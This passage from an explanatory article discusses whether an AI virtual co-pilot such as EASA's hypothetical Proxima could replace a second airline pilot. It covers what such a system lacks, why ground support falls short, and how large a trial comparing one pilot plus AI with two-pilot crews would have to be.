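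Roelen and van Droogenbroeck explain that regulators accept a single pilot in small aircraft partly because fewer people would die in a crash. A good safety record in six-seat jets would therefore not be enough to justify one pilot in an airliner with 300 passengers.

### Proxima and the empty seat

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning includes Proxima, a hypothetical virtual co-pilot for single-pilot flight. EASA lists it as an example of pilot–AI teaming, which Issue 02 classifies as Level 2.

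A Level 2 co-pilot could share the workload and check the pilot's actions, but it could not take over from an incapacitated pilot, because Level 2 relies on a human who can override the machine. The system would then need the authority EASA associates with Level 3, at least for an emergency landing. A virtual co-pilot for single-pilot flight therefore has to meet both sets of requirements and recognise when to switch from one to the other.

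The systems described so far cover parts of the second pilot's job:

| Second pilot's contribution | What automation can offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-checking | Comparing settings with clearances, checklists and sensors | A reliable check on open-ended decisions, such as whether to divert |
| Workload relief | Running checklists, tuning radios, calculating landing distances | Relief when the AI itself fails and returns its tasks |
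| Cover for incapacity | Prompts, eye tracking, automatic emergency landing | Reliable detection of subtle impairment |
| Judgement in unforeseen events | Suggesting airports and comparing options | Evidence of good advice in situations its developers didn't foresee |

An AI could help soonest with cross-checking. The pilot who headed for Lisbon needed only a message that the airport had closed. Several pilots in the A350 experiment asked for a system that would propose airports based on weather, runway length and the aircraft's failures. Such a system would have caught the Lisbon error but would not have helped anyone decide whether the passenger was ill enough to justify landing.

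A colleague on the ground could supply some of the missing judgement. But NASA's simulations of ground support, described earlier, kept a second human in the crew and only moved that person to the ground. If every flight needed its own pilot on the ground, the airline would save little. If one person supported many flights, that person might be busy with another aircraft when a pilot needed help. Ground support also fails if the data link fails, which could happen in the same emergency that disables the pilot.

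### What a trial would have to show

For an AI to count as a crew member, one pilot with the AI would have to perform as well as two pilots in the same situations. A trial would therefore need to compare pilots using the AI with ordinary two-pilot crews, which the A350 experiment did not do. A third group of pilots, each flying alone without the AI, would show how much the AI contributed.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose two-pilot crews make a serious, uncorrected error in 10% of difficult scenarios, and regulators will accept the AI only if the rate with one pilot is less than 5 percentage points higher. The approximate number of runs needed in each group is:

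n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.05² ≈ 445

The first two numbers correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of reaching that confidence if the two arrangements are equally safe. Two groups would need about 890 runs, while EASA's A350 experiment had 18. Even with 890 runs, a margin of 5 points might be too large for an airliner.

The scenarios would need to include the cases that are worst for a lone pilot:

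- the resting pilot wakes from deep sleep, at night
- the evidence is ambiguous, as with the ill passenger
- the AI gives wrong advice or stops working during another emergency
- the pilot becomes confused or drowsy but doesn't collapse

The last is difficult to stage. An actor can slump in the seat or give strange answers, but can't reproduce the changes in heart rate and eye movement that a real illness causes. By the testing formula used for failure rates, showing that a detector misses fewer than one case in 1,000 would take about 3,000 realistic cases without a miss. A false alarm matters less under eMCO than with automatic landing, because it only wakes a colleague. Designers could therefore make the detector very sensitive, unless frequent false alarms ruined the resting pilot's sleep or led crews to ignore the detector.

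Success with a single pilot in cruise would not justify having only one for the whole flight. In cruise, an autopilot can usually hold the aircraft steady for the minutes a resting colleague needs to wake up. Near the ground, according to Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, a pilot's incapacitation must be detected almost instantly, or the aircraft must be able to protect itself.

An airline could begin collecting evidence without removing a pilot from the crew. One pilot in the A350 experiment suggested starting eMCO on the North Atlantic routes, where controllers communicate by data link and all the traffic is professional. There, one pilot could work with the AI during cruise while the other stayed awake in the second seat and stepped in only when necessary. The airline would record every error that the AI missed and the second pilot caught, and the second pilot could correct it.
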